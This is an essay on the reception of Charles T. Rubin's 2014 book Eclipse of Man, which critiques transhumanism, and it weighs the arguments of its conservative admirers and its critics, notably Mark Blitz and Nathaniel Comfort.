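# The reception of Charles T. Rubin's Eclipse of Man

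## What Eclipse of Man argues

*Eclipse of Man: Human Extinction and the Meaning of Progress* is a book by the American political scientist Charles T. Rubin, published by Encounter Books on 2 September 2014. It is about transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and restricted intelligence. Rubin argues that the wish to move beyond humanity amounts to a wish for human extinction, even when the people who hold it speak only of health, long life and greater intelligence.

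Rubin taught political philosophy at Duquesne, a Catholic university in Pittsburgh, and had earlier written *The Green Crusade*, a critique of popular environmentalist writers. He was also a contributing editor of The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, and wrote for Futurisms, its blog on transhumanism. *Eclipse of Man* belongs to the New Atlantis Books series, and the journal said on Futurisms that it was "delighted to have just published" a colleague's work. Anything the journal wrote about the book is therefore closer to a publisher's notice than to a review.

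Encounter and The New Atlantis described the book differently. In Encounter's jacket copy, the posthuman dream runs through "much of modern science and contemporary progressivism". The New Atlantis's page for the book omits this charge and instead contrasts transhumanist visions with the subtler futures of good fiction writers. The journal's wording describes the contents better. Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of science who disliked the book, estimated in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man*, a 2016 review for Issues in Science and Technology, that a good third of it consists of plot summaries.

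### The vocabulary of the dispute

A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans that differs from them so much that the word "human" no longer applies. Transhumanists tend to define posthumans by what they would gain. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist ideas of world order, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on beings with "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". Rubin instead defines posthumans by what would be lost. Both descriptions fit the same being, so much of the dispute is over which matters more.

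Human enhancement means the use of medicine or technology to raise abilities above the normal human range, as opposed to curing disease. The border is thin in practice: electronics that restored sight to a blind person could also let a sighted person see parts of the spectrum that are now invisible. A bioconservative is someone who opposes radical enhancement in order to protect human nature or dignity. Comfort puts Rubin in this camp, beside Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Bill McKibben. (Transhumanists have a ruder word, "BioLuddite".)

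An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* counts the philosopher Toby Ord as a transhumanist. Ord puts the chance that humanity destroys itself within a century at about one in six. Rubin worries instead about what happens if transhumanists achieve what they intend. He writes in his introduction that older visions of apocalypse treated the end of man as a consequence of hubris that people ought to avoid, whereas for transhumanists it is "the deliberate goal sought".

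### From improvement to replacement

In a passage from the introduction that The New Atlantis reprinted, Rubin writes that people in the ancient world could only resign themselves to misery, poverty, illness and death. Francis Bacon and René Descartes helped turn these into problems for human ingenuity to solve, and Rubin grants that the results have been marvellous. He does not object to medicine or rising wealth, but he is puzzled by how anyone gets from Bacon's "relief of man's estate", which meant better conditions for human life, to the view that human life should give way to something else.

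His answer is partly historical. The Marquis de Condorcet, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment, still hoped for better humans. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Condorcet asked whether it would be absurd to expect the human race to improve without limit and its lifespan to have no fixed upper bound. The English economist Thomas Malthus countered that population tends to outgrow the food supply, so material progress runs into scarcity. Michael Palmer, in a 2016 review of *Eclipse of Man*, names Malthus among the thinkers Rubin cites. Charles Darwin then removed the assumption that there was a fixed human species to improve. *Cosmos-politanism* also separates the old fantasies of human improvement from the modern ones, and places the break after Darwin.

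Some writers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries concluded from the ideas of Malthus and Darwin that human beings should be changed. They reasoned that the earth would never satisfy human beings as they are, and that the present form of the species was only temporary. Malthus and Darwin had not recommended replacing human beings themselves. Rubin holds that today's transhumanists have inherited the later writers' conclusion, often without knowing where it came from.

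Rubin's philosophical argument starts from the fact that transhumanists have to recruit human beings, and so promise goods that human beings already want. He replies that intelligence, pleasure and power are good in certain human contexts and can become meaningless or destructive outside them. His earlier book chapter, *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2008), gives examples. Compassion is admirable because people are separated by their bodies and can suffer. The wish to be a better person is admirable because becoming one is hard and cannot be bought. If the being changes enough, "better" no longer has a settled meaning, and there is no standard for calling the change progress. Rubin also warns, in a sentence from the final chapter that Mark Blitz quotes in *A review of Eclipse of Man* (Claremont Review of Books, 2015), that "people like us" will be gone before the promised goods arrive.

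Rubin's argument depends more on the missing standard than on the missing beneficiary. People often give things up for others who will not resemble them, including grandchildren, and nobody thinks them confused. Rubin must also claim that we cannot tell whether our successors' lives would be good. But if posthuman values are opaque to us, we cannot call them worse than ours either. Rubin accepts this. His conclusion is about the burden of proof: humans should not abandon human life before they have "understood it and appreciated it on its own terms".

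Transhumanists can answer that nobody has to take part, and that people who like being human may stay so. Rubin thinks competition would make this freedom meaningless. If the enhanced far outproduce everyone else, those who decline will fall to a very low status or die out. Law & Liberty's *Rebooting Human Nature*, a favourable review, quotes his grim joke that consistent "bioluddites" will then be "self-eliminating". The 2008 chapter draws a comparison with television. Few Americans then owned a big plasma screen with every channel, but nearly all had some sort of set, and only a tiny fraction refused on principle. The chapter also argues that since the state may already step in when parents refuse a necessary blood transfusion for a child, it might one day step in when they refuse a standard genetic modification.

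### The five chapters

*Eclipse of Man* has an introduction and five chapters, with Rubin's own short stories as prologues. Chapter 1, "The Future in the Past", traces the genealogy of transhumanism from Condorcet to Winwood Reade, the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to raise the dead, and the French astronomer Camille Flammarion. Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), which First Things' *Early Transhumanism* quotes at length, already has the tone of later writers. Reade claims that our bodies belong to the lower animals, that our minds have outgrown them, and that science will transform our bodies by means we cannot yet understand.

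Rubin then turns to two twentieth-century British scientists, J.B.S. Haldane and J.D. Bernal. In Haldane's vision, as Comfort summarises it, human selfishness destroys the earth, and the species has a chance only if man becomes one of the works of man. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, an essay in The New Atlantis, adds that Haldane expected morality to adapt to new material conditions, which would leave no fixed moral standard for judging them. Bernal imagined humanity's part-machine replacements ruling and watching over contented, ignorant humans in a world engineered to protect them.

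The second chapter, "Discovering Inhumanity", turns to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), in which astronomers scan the sky for signals from other civilisations. SETI researchers reason that humans have barely begun to reach beyond their own planet, so anyone they contact will almost certainly be more advanced. The chapter's role in a book on transhumanism is to show people growing accustomed to the idea of superior beings before anyone proposes to become one. Rubin pairs the astronomers with Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*. As Catholic World Report's *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)* recounts, alien guardians in the novel prepare humanity for its next evolutionary leap, the children merge into a disembodied collective mind, and the forces this releases destroy the Earth. Clarke is also known for remarking that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable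 from magic. In a 1996 SETI conference paper, Rubin had added the corollary that any sufficiently advanced benevolence is indistinguishable from malevolence.

Chapter 3, "Enabling Inhumanity", is about means, chiefly nanotechnology, the hope of building with machines the size of molecules. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) presents it as expanding people's choices, including choices about their own bodies. Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995) shows a society that has the technology and must deal with its consequences. Rubin had praised the novel in 2008 for a point he thinks transhumanists miss: once people can make nearly anything, deciding what they should make becomes the harder task, and Stephenson's most successful societies are those that cultivate restraint. Rubin also gives nearer-term examples. Tiny machines might destroy cancer cells, and devices like those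 that already treat macular degeneration might sharpen a military sniper's eyesight. There could be good reasons to permit either.

The longest chapter, "Perfecting Inhumanity", covers the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others who expect minds to leave biology behind. They regard the mind as the essential self and the body as a replaceable support. Rubin points out that some of them also come to doubt the self, which one calls a "user illusion", so a programme that promised individuals endless life ends up with no individuals.

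Chapter 5, "The Real Meaning of Progress", is about half as long as the others and presents Rubin's alternative. He compares three versions of the Icarus story and dwells on *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, the painting associated with Pieter Bruegel the Elder, in which a farmer keeps ploughing while the boy's legs disappear into the sea. Rubin observes that people grew food, traded goods and had disobedient children four thousand years before Bruegel, and that such continuities allow people to recognise a change as an improvement. He welcomes innovation, but would judge it by its effect on ordinary human life and go slowly enough to learn what it does. He calls this modesty, and also defends it on the ground that limited and flawed creators are likely to pass their flaws on to whatever they create. He recommends a habit of judgement and draws no line between permitted and forbidden enhancements.

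### A judgement, with little forecasting

Blitz notes that Rubin does not predict the direction of science. Rubin avoids this deliberately. He had written in 2003 that calling the posthuman future impossible is a bet that we know the limits of human ingenuity, and that both sides are only speculating about feasibility. He asks instead whether that future is worth wanting, so his main argument does not depend on whether mind uploading will ever work.

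Rubin argues that the transhumanist future matters even if it never comes, because a "grand vision" affects decisions long before anyone fulfils it. People will choose particular technologies out of curiosity, commercial interest or military need, and they will be able to use the transhumanist vision to justify some choices over others. He compares it with Marxism, which also offered its followers a place in the vanguard of history. However, his claim that people could not in practice opt out is still a prediction about competition and law, and it needs a kind of evidence that a moral argument cannot supply.

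Rubin had made most of these arguments before 2014, and the differences between the earlier texts matter because some later replies address them. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, written for the first issue of The New Atlantis in spring 2003, is about robots and machine minds. It introduced his word "extinctionists" for people who welcome or work towards the replacement of human beings, with Moravec and Kurzweil as its chief examples. Moravec held that a person is a pattern which could move to a machine, yet admitted that such immortals would have to "die bit by bit" as they replaced their parts to keep up with competitors. Rubin asked who the "we" in these promises could be, and ended with the complaint about absent beneficiaries that he repeats in the book. *The Rhetoric of Extinction* (2006), a review of four books by Ramez Naam, James Hughes, Joel Garreau and Michael Chorost,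 is about methods of persuasion. Rubin called the case for enhancement a "bait and switch" because it opens with sick and disabled people and closes with unlimited choice for everyone. He argued that it also undercuts itself, since compassion for the disabled presupposes a norm of health, and that norm could equally be a reason to refuse some enhancements. The 2008 chapter challenged the movement's public statements, chiefly Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* and Max More's *Principles of Extropy*, along with the work of David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering by re-engineering the brain. In it, Rubin accused transhumanists of nihilism because they praise diversity and choice without any account of what is worth choosing. He was also more careful there than the word "extinctionist" suggests, conceding that his arguments "cannot prove that successful transhumanism will result in human extinction".

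## The first reviews, by conservative writers

Three conservative writers endorsed *Eclipse of Man* for its publisher, and The New Atlantis prints their praise on its page for the book. Diana Schaub, a political scientist at Loyola University Maryland, admired how Rubin traced the path from the wish for human betterment to a "nihilistic embrace of human extinction". She also liked his use of myths, films and paintings to make a philosophical case. Yuval Levin, the editor of the quarterly National Affairs, stressed that Rubin had identified an "extinctionist project" more than a decade before, and thought the new book brought out the confusions in it. Peter Lawler, who taught government at Berry College in Georgia, complained that pundits were absorbed in political progressivism while the real energy lay in "techno-progressivism". He hoped the book would help readers choose against the excesses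 of the transhumanist future, "or at least mitigate" them.

Endorsements are advertising, and Levin was close to the people who produced the book. He was a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a think tank in Washington. So was the editor of The New Atlantis, according to *Adam Keiper*, his contributor's page at the Claremont Review of Books. The journal's staff praised the book more strongly than any of the endorsers. On Futurisms, they announced "our new book" and said that nobody had written "more intelligently and perceptively" than Rubin on the moral and political side of these questions. Rubin's hosts at Texas Tech University were nearly as warm. They described transhumanism's counsels as "deceptive" in *Transhumanism and its Discontents*, the Institute for the Study of Western Civilization's notice for a lecture he gave there. The reviewers also liked the book, but they wrote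 at greater length, and most of them disputed something in it.

### Can ordinary life compete with a grand vision?

The Law & Liberty reviewer disclosed in a footnote: "I am listed by Dr. Rubin in his acknowledgements." The review is friendly, as one would expect, but the reviewer also raises a hard question.

The reviewer particularly valued the book's history. Transhumanists present their ideas as new, but the reviewer thinks they are wrong, perhaps because they have not read their predecessors. If people have been proposing to supersede humanity since the Enlightenment, others have been objecting for about as long, and critics today can use their objections. The reviewer also mentions two older ways of living with human imperfection. One places human beings between the beasts and the gods, with virtues that suit that position. The other regards them as sinful but capable of salvation.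 Transhumanists indignantly reject both because both accept imperfection as permanent.

The reviewer then concludes that because transhumanists have dismissed nature as a guide and cast religion aside, they have "no moral core" from which to defend human extinction. This conclusion is too hasty. David Pearce, one of the transhumanists Rubin had criticised in 2008, wants to abolish suffering. He may be willing to sacrifice too much for this, but it is a moral aim, and it does not depend on religion or on respect for nature as it stands.

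The reviewer is better on Rubin's comparison with Marxism, whose defeat, Rubin writes, "remains an incompletely accomplished task". Such grand visions are hard to defeat, the reviewer explains, because Western societies have none of their own to set against them. These societies treat religion and the meaning of life as matters for individual conscience. They offer people rights and liberties, but leave them to find a place or fail to find one. The reviewer thinks this makes Western societies permanently vulnerable to totalitarian ideas, of which transhumanism is only the latest.

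Rubin's alternative looks weak from this angle. He defends the worth of ordinary life, in which people find meaning through their own past and their relationships with others, and he recommends modesty about what anyone can predict. The reviewer asks how such a defence could "ever dissuade those lured by the grand vision offered by transhumanism", and replies at the end of the review that resisting grand visions is a permanent task for the West and that Rubin has set a worthy example. This encourages people who already value ordinary life to stand firm, but it doesn't explain how Rubin could dissuade those drawn to transhumanism.

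Rubin has a better answer than the one his reviewer gives him. By his own account, most of the people whose choices could lead to a posthuman future will have some immediate purpose, and few of them need to be transhumanists. An argument about what a device would do to ordinary life might persuade them even if it didn't persuade committed transhumanists. The comparison with Marxism is weak for the same reason, since a manufacturer, unlike a revolutionary party, needs only buyers and doesn't have to convert anyone.

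That answer works only if people can accept one technology and refuse another, and the reviewer doubts that they can. Anyone who approves tiny machines to treat cancer or to sharpen a sniper's eyesight will, the reviewer writes, be "willy-nilly entering the transhumanist future", even if approving them is wise. The reviewer reports that Rubin insists on looking at the transhumanist project as a whole and not at one application at a time. But an opinion of the whole project does not settle what to do about the cancer treatment, and Rubin's own advice to go slowly and watch the effects applies to particular cases.

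### Creative destruction at home

Jerry Salyer, a Catholic convert who taught philosophy and wrote freelance, reviewed the book for Catholic World Report. He disclosed no tie to Rubin. He recommended *Eclipse of Man* "without reservation" and thought it a model of how scholars should approach biotechnology, robotics and computing. He especially approved of how Rubin drew on the humanities, including in a discussion of Tolstoy's attack on Enlightenment abstraction in *War and Peace*. Salyer took from the book the lesson that people should learn to master the extraordinary tools they already have, morally and spiritually as well as technically, before they covet stronger ones.

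Salyer has some sympathy for the longing behind transhumanism. He recalls that the Christian writer C.S. Lewis admired Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*. Lewis thought Clarke had at least sensed that human beings exist for something grander than neat lawns and secure pensions. A reader who agrees with Lewis will find it harder to be satisfied with a defence of ordinary life, and Salyer, being religious, can direct the longing elsewhere.

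Salyer's disagreement with Rubin is political. In his introduction Rubin contrasts the "mere destruction" of older apocalyptic visions with transhumanism's "creative destruction", in which people redesign humanity to remove the flaws that might otherwise ruin it. The phrase is better known from economics, where it describes new industries destroying old ones. Salyer replies that creative destruction is already the guiding principle of America's political and intellectual leaders, including many who call themselves conservatives. He quotes Michael Ledeen, a conservative commentator, who boasted in 2002 that Americans "tear down the old order every day" in business, science, art and law. He also cites Senator Rand Paul's enthusiasm for the destructive side of markets and a remark by President Obama about people being able to remake themselves as they choose. Salyer thought the transhumanists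 he had met were honest enough to follow American liberalism to its logical conclusion, and they did not strike him as misanthropes.

Salyer contradicts the Law & Liberty reviewer, who sees transhumanism as a threat to a liberal society that lacks a vision of its own. Salyer thinks liberal society has had a vision all along, and that transhumanists share it. His quotations show that politicians and pundits of both parties like to talk about remaking things, but not that liberalism leads to the replacement of humanity. Ledeen, for example, was writing about a war on terrorists. Liberals who believe that each person has rights also have a reason to oppose a future in which enhanced people push aside the unwilling.

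Salyer's other complaint does more damage to Rubin's position. He reads *Childhood's End* as a parable of small-town America, whose way of life a distant elite regards as a stage to leave behind. He writes that corporations have absorbed local economies, daycare has displaced motherhood, and television has supplanted family history. Much dehumanisation has therefore happened without genetic engineering, and Salyer says that coping with it "must be our first priority". Rubin proposes to judge innovations by how they affect the continuities of ordinary life, but his examples of continuity are very general: growing food, trading goods, raising disobedient children. All of these have survived the changes Salyer laments, so Rubin's standard is too broad to settle whether the chain store was a break with human life, though it can identify a hive mind as one.

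### What the religious reviewers missed

Dan Cloer's *The Meaning of Life*, published in the religious magazine Vision in spring 2015, reviewed Rubin together with the biologist Edward O. Wilson and the physicist Marcelo Gleiser. Wilson holds that human beings are an accident of evolution and answer to no power but their own. Cloer then presents Rubin's transhumanists as people who propose to use that power on themselves. He summarises Rubin sympathetically and agrees that nobody can define progress without some wider sense of what life is for, but he often found it hard to pick out Rubin's voice among the "copious quotes and references". Nathaniel Comfort, a hostile reviewer, complained similarly about the plot summaries, so this criticism does not depend on a reader's politics.

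Cloer ends with the book of Ecclesiastes and the claim that people without faith in a Creator must invent a meaning for themselves. Marvin Olasky makes the same point in *God, man, and war*, a round-up of recent books for the Christian magazine WORLD that gives Rubin two sentences. Olasky calls the discussion of novels "fascinating" but regrets that Rubin "doesn't propose the biblical alternative".

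Both men wanted a foundation that Rubin does not supply. He asks readers to respect given human nature but says little about why what is given should have authority. A believer can answer that God gave it. Because Rubin says so little, an atheist who is attached to ordinary human life can accept his argument as it stands, but he also has no reply to anyone who sees human nature as unfinished and open to improvement.

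### Blitz on generations and permanent goods

Mark Blitz, a political philosopher at Claremont McKenna College in California, wrote the most searching of the favourable reviews, for the fall 2015 issue of the Claremont Review of Books. The editor of The New Atlantis has also written for this conservative quarterly, but the connection is thin, and Blitz was not gentle with Rubin's argument. He praised Rubin's restraint and his "fair, judicious, and critical summaries" of the transhumanists. To illustrate Rubin's worry about who would be left to enjoy the benefits, Blitz wrote that it is as if someone persuaded birds to become aeroplanes and then asked what remained of the birds.

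Blitz wished that Rubin had been more systematic. The book moves between imagined futures in which everybody merges into a hive mind, people become patterns that can take on various bodies, or people become immortal and multiply faster than they can find resources. Each future depends on a guess about which human characteristics will remain, and in what form, at each stage. Blitz thought the questions would then be how the successors treat the people who remain during the transition and whether the change is for the better.

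He was calm about the transition. He thought gradual change might resemble the way one generation already gives way to the next, with some respect for the elders and occasional irritation at their habits. Even if the change came all at once, he saw no reason why the new beings should not respect their parents, who would soon die out. He conceded that people who wished to stay as they were might present special difficulties, but doubted that these difficulties would be both new and widespread.

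The comparison fits slow change within families better than it fits Rubin's worry. Parents bring up the children who succeed them, and the older generation would die in any case. People who lose their livelihoods to enhanced rivals may have decades still to live, and if the successors are machines that nobody raised, nobody can count on them to care for humans as children care for their parents. In his opening paragraph, Blitz imagines the last humans as "inferior relics, stuffed for museums", which conflicts with the comparison. He does not take up Rubin's argument that competition would make refusal meaningless.

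Blitz's challenge about the value of the change is more serious. He starts from the idea that promises about the future are attractive because they connect with truth, beauty and virtue, which people desire now. Nobody today could reasonably object to greater intelligence, more artistic talent or better health if these helped us, or those we love, to reach such goods, so it would be odd to object to the same improvements in our successors. Blitz holds that the goods cannot change, although our appreciation of them may, and he asks what other goods there could be.

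He considers the objection that ease would spoil achievement. He answers that effort gets its worth from the end it serves, and that nobody would go back to a daily struggle for survival just because security has made people less industrious. He grants that some results are worthless without the effort. For example, an unearned victory is not really a victory, and a correct opinion falls short if its holder does not understand it. Posthumans might balance effort and result in new ways, as people already do, but they would be balancing things we recognise.

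Blitz also expects continuity because some things will remain scarce. However much becomes available in virtual form, there are "only so many actual houses on actual beautiful beaches", and not everyone can be famous or powerful. Beings who face such limits will still disagree, need to tell the loyal from the fickle, and have politics. Blitz suggests that if our successors are more equal in talent and less dependent on economic enterprise, something like liberal democracy "will and should prevail". He says that none of this is guaranteed, and he gives no reason to expect people to become more equal, whereas Rubin expects enhancement to widen the gap between them.

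### The reply on Futurisms

An unsigned post on Futurisms answered Blitz on behalf of The New Atlantis. It calls Rubin "our own" and ends with a link for ordering the book, so it is a publisher's reply as well as a philosophical one. The writer concentrates on truth and virtue, leaving beauty aside as complicated and as the good that a radical shift in human nature would be most likely to transform.

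The writer takes Blitz to be arguing that these goods are permanent because they grow out of physical facts. Resources are limited, so interests clash, and wherever interests clash it matters who is honest. But Blitz also expects our experience of birth, death, locality and the body to change, and the writer thinks this admission "wiped away" the whole structure. Some transhumanists imagine a future in which death is optional, individual minds merge, and a vast thinking entity absorbs the resources of the universe. The writer concludes that truth and virtue might remain good in such a future, but that our descendants might "lose forever the ability" to orient themselves by them. The post does not explain why greater power would have this effect. Presumably the writer thinks that people learn virtue by dealing with limits and would forget it once the limits were gone.

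This defence of Rubin's warning requires giving up one of his premises. Rubin had written that transhumanists abandon their promises in favour of "willful change toward incomprehensible outcomes", and that their ideas lack the moral content needed to tell progress from regress. Anyone who fears that posthumans will lose sight of truth and virtue already assumes that these would still be good for posthumans, and uses them as a standard to judge a posthuman life worse. If we can use that standard to condemn a posthuman life, we can also use it to approve one in which truth and virtue flourish.

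Rubin and Blitz are partly talking about different goods. Rubin's examples of goods that can lose their worth outside human life are intelligence, pleasure and power, while Blitz's permanent goods are truth, beauty and virtue. One can consistently hold that intelligence is worthless in some settings and that truth is valuable in all of them. They do disagree about virtue, because Rubin ties compassion, which is a virtue, to the fact that people live in separate bodies and can suffer.

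Whether virtue would matter to posthumans depends on which posthumans one has in mind. Scarcity makes honesty and loyalty matter only where several beings have separate interests. Posthumans who remained individuals would compete for scarce goods such as beach houses and would need to know whom to trust, and we can understand that much about them without knowing what their bodies are made of. A single merged mind would have nobody to deceive or betray, so it would have no occasion for most of what we call virtue. Truth would still matter to it, because it would have to get its physics right if it wanted to rearrange the matter of the universe.

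If Blitz is right, the posthuman future is less incomprehensible than Rubin says, though how much less depends on what survives of individuality, mortality and the body. Rubin could have settled more of this by sorting his futures as Blitz wanted. He still has a fallback, because Blitz admits that permanent goods do not tell us precisely how our "future almost-selves" will live. We might know that truth and virtue would be good for our successors without knowing whether they would have them. That uncertainty supports caution, but it turns Rubin's objection into one about risk. Transhumanists could try to answer it with evidence, for instance that people who had taken some enhancement were as honest and as capable of friendship as before. Such evidence would not answer Rubin's original claim that nobody has a standard by which to judge.

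## The critical reviews of 2016 and Rubin's reply

Two critical reviews of *Eclipse of Man* appeared in 2016, each about three pages long. Nathaniel Comfort, a historian of science, wrote one for the spring issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. Michael Palmer, director of technology for a school district in Missouri, wrote the other for *The Councilor*, a social studies journal. Rubin answered Comfort on the website of *The New Atlantis*, and the book's editor added a comment below the reply.

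The main journals of bioethics and political theory seem not to have reviewed the book. David Winyard reviewed it in 2017 for an online journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Publicity for the book quotes the Financial Times, which credited Rubin with spotting "a disquieting tendency" among technological idealists to see humanity itself as the problem.

Comfort thought transhumanism's supporters and its conservative opponents were both sensationalist, and he ended by warning against any attempt to direct human evolution. He disagreed with Rubin about how to make the case against transhumanism and what to recommend instead.

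### Rubin's choice of texts

Comfort called the book "peculiarly haphazard". He thought it neither surveys transhumanism broadly nor examines its main tenets in depth, and that Rubin never argues that the texts he chose are landmarks. Comfort pictured Rubin choosing them by running a finger along his own bookshelf and pulling down a favourite.

Rubin does give a reason for including the older writers. He says in the first chapter that they were influential in their own time, even if few people remember them now. Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man*, for instance, had gone through eighteen English and seventeen American editions by 1910, and W.E.B. Du Bois, H.G. Wells and George Orwell all found something in it to praise.

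Rubin's reply pointed to a line of argument that Comfort had missed. From page 15 onwards, the book presents transhumanism as the result of the crisis that Malthus and Darwin caused for Enlightenment ideas of progress. Condorcet had expected better teaching to turn what once took genius into common knowledge, so that each generation would start further ahead. Comfort mentions Condorcet but not how Malthus or Darwin figure in the book. This is a serious omission, because the history explains much of the selection that Comfort found arbitrary. But Rubin exaggerated when he wrote that Comfort "avoids mentioning that the book has any arguments at all", since Comfort does report Rubin's claim that people who make infinite possibility their goal lose their moral compass.

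Comfort's own opening example belongs to the same history. *Molecular Biology, Eugenics and Euphenics* (Lederberg 1963), a short article in Nature, considered what the new molecular biology might mean for human beings. Joshua Lederberg was a bacterial geneticist, and "euphenics" was his word for intervening in human development instead of in the genes. As Comfort tells it, Lederberg feared that technology was advancing faster than natural evolution could adapt people to it. He thought pollution and nuclear war therefore required humans to take control of their genetics, development and environment. "Man, unless he grows less 'human,' may destroy himself," Lederberg concluded. Rubin attributes almost the same reasoning to transhumanists, who would redesign humanity to save it from its own flaws. Comfort admires Lederberg's scientific temper and contrasts it with the excitement of today's futurists.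 Still, the fact that a leading scientist made this argument in Nature is good evidence for Rubin's claim that the idea has a long and respectable past.

Comfort also asked why Rubin had picked nanotechnology as the means of leaving humanity behind rather than genomics or neuroscience. He suspected nanotechnology was a pretext. He read Stephenson's novel as a dark picture of where Drexler's freedom of choice leads, and inferred that Rubin really objects to "technophilic libertarianism". This is a perceptive reading, since Rubin had complained for years that transhumanists praise choice without saying what is worth choosing. Neither Rubin nor his editor addressed it.

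### Nine pages or a third of the book

Rubin answered Comfort's estimate of the plot summaries with his own count. He found nine pages in 215, or about 4 percent, "by a generous count". The 215 pages include the notes, which begin on page 187 according to the book's table of contents. The main text ends by page 182, so the summaries take up nearer 5 percent of it.

A third of the main text would be about sixty pages, so the gap is too wide to be a miscount, and the two men must have been counting different things. Rubin counted only passages that retell the fictional works important to his argument. He said that Comfort could not tell a summary from an analysis, and that the pages on Drexler, which Comfort had called a synopsis, were also analysis. Rubin's distinction is fair, but close reading feels like summary to a reader who cannot see what point it is leading to.

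### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

The chapter on SETI puzzled Comfort because nothing in the search for alien signals requires anyone to alter humanity. He also saw a kind of modesty, which Rubin recommends, in the researchers' "assumption of mediocrity" that any aliens they hear from will be more advanced than humans. He concluded that SETI was a poor case study for Rubin.

At least one writer sympathetic to transhumanism had already connected it with SETI, though Rubin does not mention this in his reply. In *On the Importance of SETI for Transhumanism* (2003), published in the transhumanist Journal of Evolution and Technology, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that the search is "of foremost importance" for the transhumanist endeavour. His article does not show that SETI researchers in general want to become posthuman, but Rubin's chapter depends only on the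 weaker claim that the search accustoms people to the idea of superior beings.

The charge about modesty is also weaker than it looks. Rubin asks for modesty about what intelligence may become, and someone with a low opinion of human beings as they are can still have unlimited confidence in that.

### Diversity, disgust and the passive voice

Comfort pointed out that the book has no women or people of colour among its main figures, and that Rubin's history of progress leaves out progressives' commitment to feminism. He accepted that these omissions did not invalidate the argument, but thought they marked the book as conservative in the more traditional sense. Rubin conceded the fact but dismissed the complaint as a "narrow dogma of diversity".

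Comfort could have made more of this. Rubin wants people to judge innovations by their effect on the continuities of ordinary life, but slavery and the subjection of women are among the longest continuities in human history. The first chapter notes in passing that Condorcet opposed both. Writers from the groups that suffered under these practices might have told Rubin which parts of ordinary life were worth keeping, and he would have had to explain how his standard separates good continuities from bad ones.

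The editor's comment was harsher than Rubin's reply. The editor described Comfort as snarky and claimed that the review contained more than a dozen "asininities". The commenter was probably Adam Keiper, because the book belongs to The New Atlantis's series and Keiper edited the journal from 2007 to 2017, according to the contributor's note to his *On the Shelf* (2017). He addresses Rubin as "Charlie" and admits that a book's editor is "not an impartial observer".

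Several of the editor's corrections are sound. Comfort wrote that readers will not find the loss of diversity among the risks Rubin discusses. The editor replied that diversity is a recurring theme, especially in the third chapter, and covers more than race and sex. The Law & Liberty review partly supports this reply, since it describes Rubin's worry that a perfected mind would treat individual traits and quirks as glitches.

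The editor also objected to the thinkers with whom Comfort had grouped Rubin. In 1997 the bioethicist Leon Kass had written of the "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that disgust at an innovation can be a sign that it is wrong. Comfort mentioned that some people mock this as the "yuck factor", summed up Rubin's thesis about extinction and added "Yuck". But Rubin argues that goods such as intelligence and pleasure lose their value outside a human context. He does not appeal to disgust, and a reader can test his claim without feeling any. Comfort was also guessing when he said Rubin believes that death gives life its meaning, and he admitted that Rubin "never puts it quite this way".

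Other corrections are less well supported. The editor denied that the book says anything about the Progressive era, the period of American reform around 1900. But Mark Blitz, in the Claremont Review of Books, lists Edward Bellamy among the book's subjects, and many reformers read Bellamy's utopian novel of 1888. Comfort's label was therefore imprecise but had some basis.

Comfort quoted three sentences from the book's conclusion and complained of "strings of passive-voice clauses". The editor called this the "funniest whopper" and replied that the passage contains no passive at all. Comfort exaggerated, but the editor was also wrong, because Rubin writes there of a future "where everything will be permitted", which is passive, and "we are left with" is arguably a second case.

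### Modesty and humility

Comfort's most important objection is to Rubin's remedy, which is for people to lower their aspirations and improve human life while remaining human. Comfort asked, "Scale back to where?" and wondered whether a "federal modesty commission" would enforce the limit. Without one, he thought, the call for modesty only expresses Rubin's moral identity and cannot hold back the "technological juggernaut".

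Comfort proposed humility about knowledge instead. He argued that technology gives people power, whereas science mostly shows them how much they do not know. In 1910 Mendelian genetics, the theory of how discrete traits pass from parents to offspring, looked like a complete account of heredity. Eugenicists used it to justify segregation, marriage restrictions and sterilisation. Comfort thinks today's transhumanists are making the same mistake, except that they want parents rather than governments to do the selecting.

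Biologists have meanwhile had to revise much of what they believed, and now see the gene as a small part of large networks that regulate one another and rearrange themselves in different environments. Comfort wrote that directing human evolution knowledgeably would require a nearly complete explanation of genetics, development, ecology, the body's microbes and the mechanisms that control how genes act. Without that, "we would almost surely muck it up". He reversed Lederberg's sentence, writing that man may destroy himself by trying to grow less human.

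Rubin called this "a beautiful, poetic sentiment" that was "quite irrelevant" to the question of how to use new powers. He argued that people may always overestimate their abilities and still be growing more able, and that controlled evolution may be achievable even if it is harder than anyone once thought. He accused Comfort of avoiding a moral question by drawing lessons from the history of science.

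Comfort's own example partly supports Rubin. The eugenicists had their genetics wrong, but sterilising people against their will would have been no more acceptable if the genetics had been right. An argument from ignorance cannot explain why, and it gets weaker as biologists learn more. Comfort could answer that every discovery reveals further complexity, so biologists will always know too little. That may be true of evolution as a whole, but particular interventions need much less knowledge. Edward Jenner vaccinated against smallpox in 1796 without knowing what a virus was. Parents might one day choose a single genetic change whose effects doctors understood well, and many such choices over several generations could add up to the transformation that Comfort says nobody knows enough to plan.

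Even so, "quite irrelevant" is too strong. Nobody can responsibly decide whether to use a power without some idea of what it will do, especially when later generations would inherit the mistakes. Rubin's advice to go slowly rests on the same point. He asks how much confidence is appropriate "in our abilities to wield the great powers" that technologists promise, in a passage Jerry Salyer quotes in Catholic World Report. Rubin had already made part of Comfort's case, though neither man acknowledged it.

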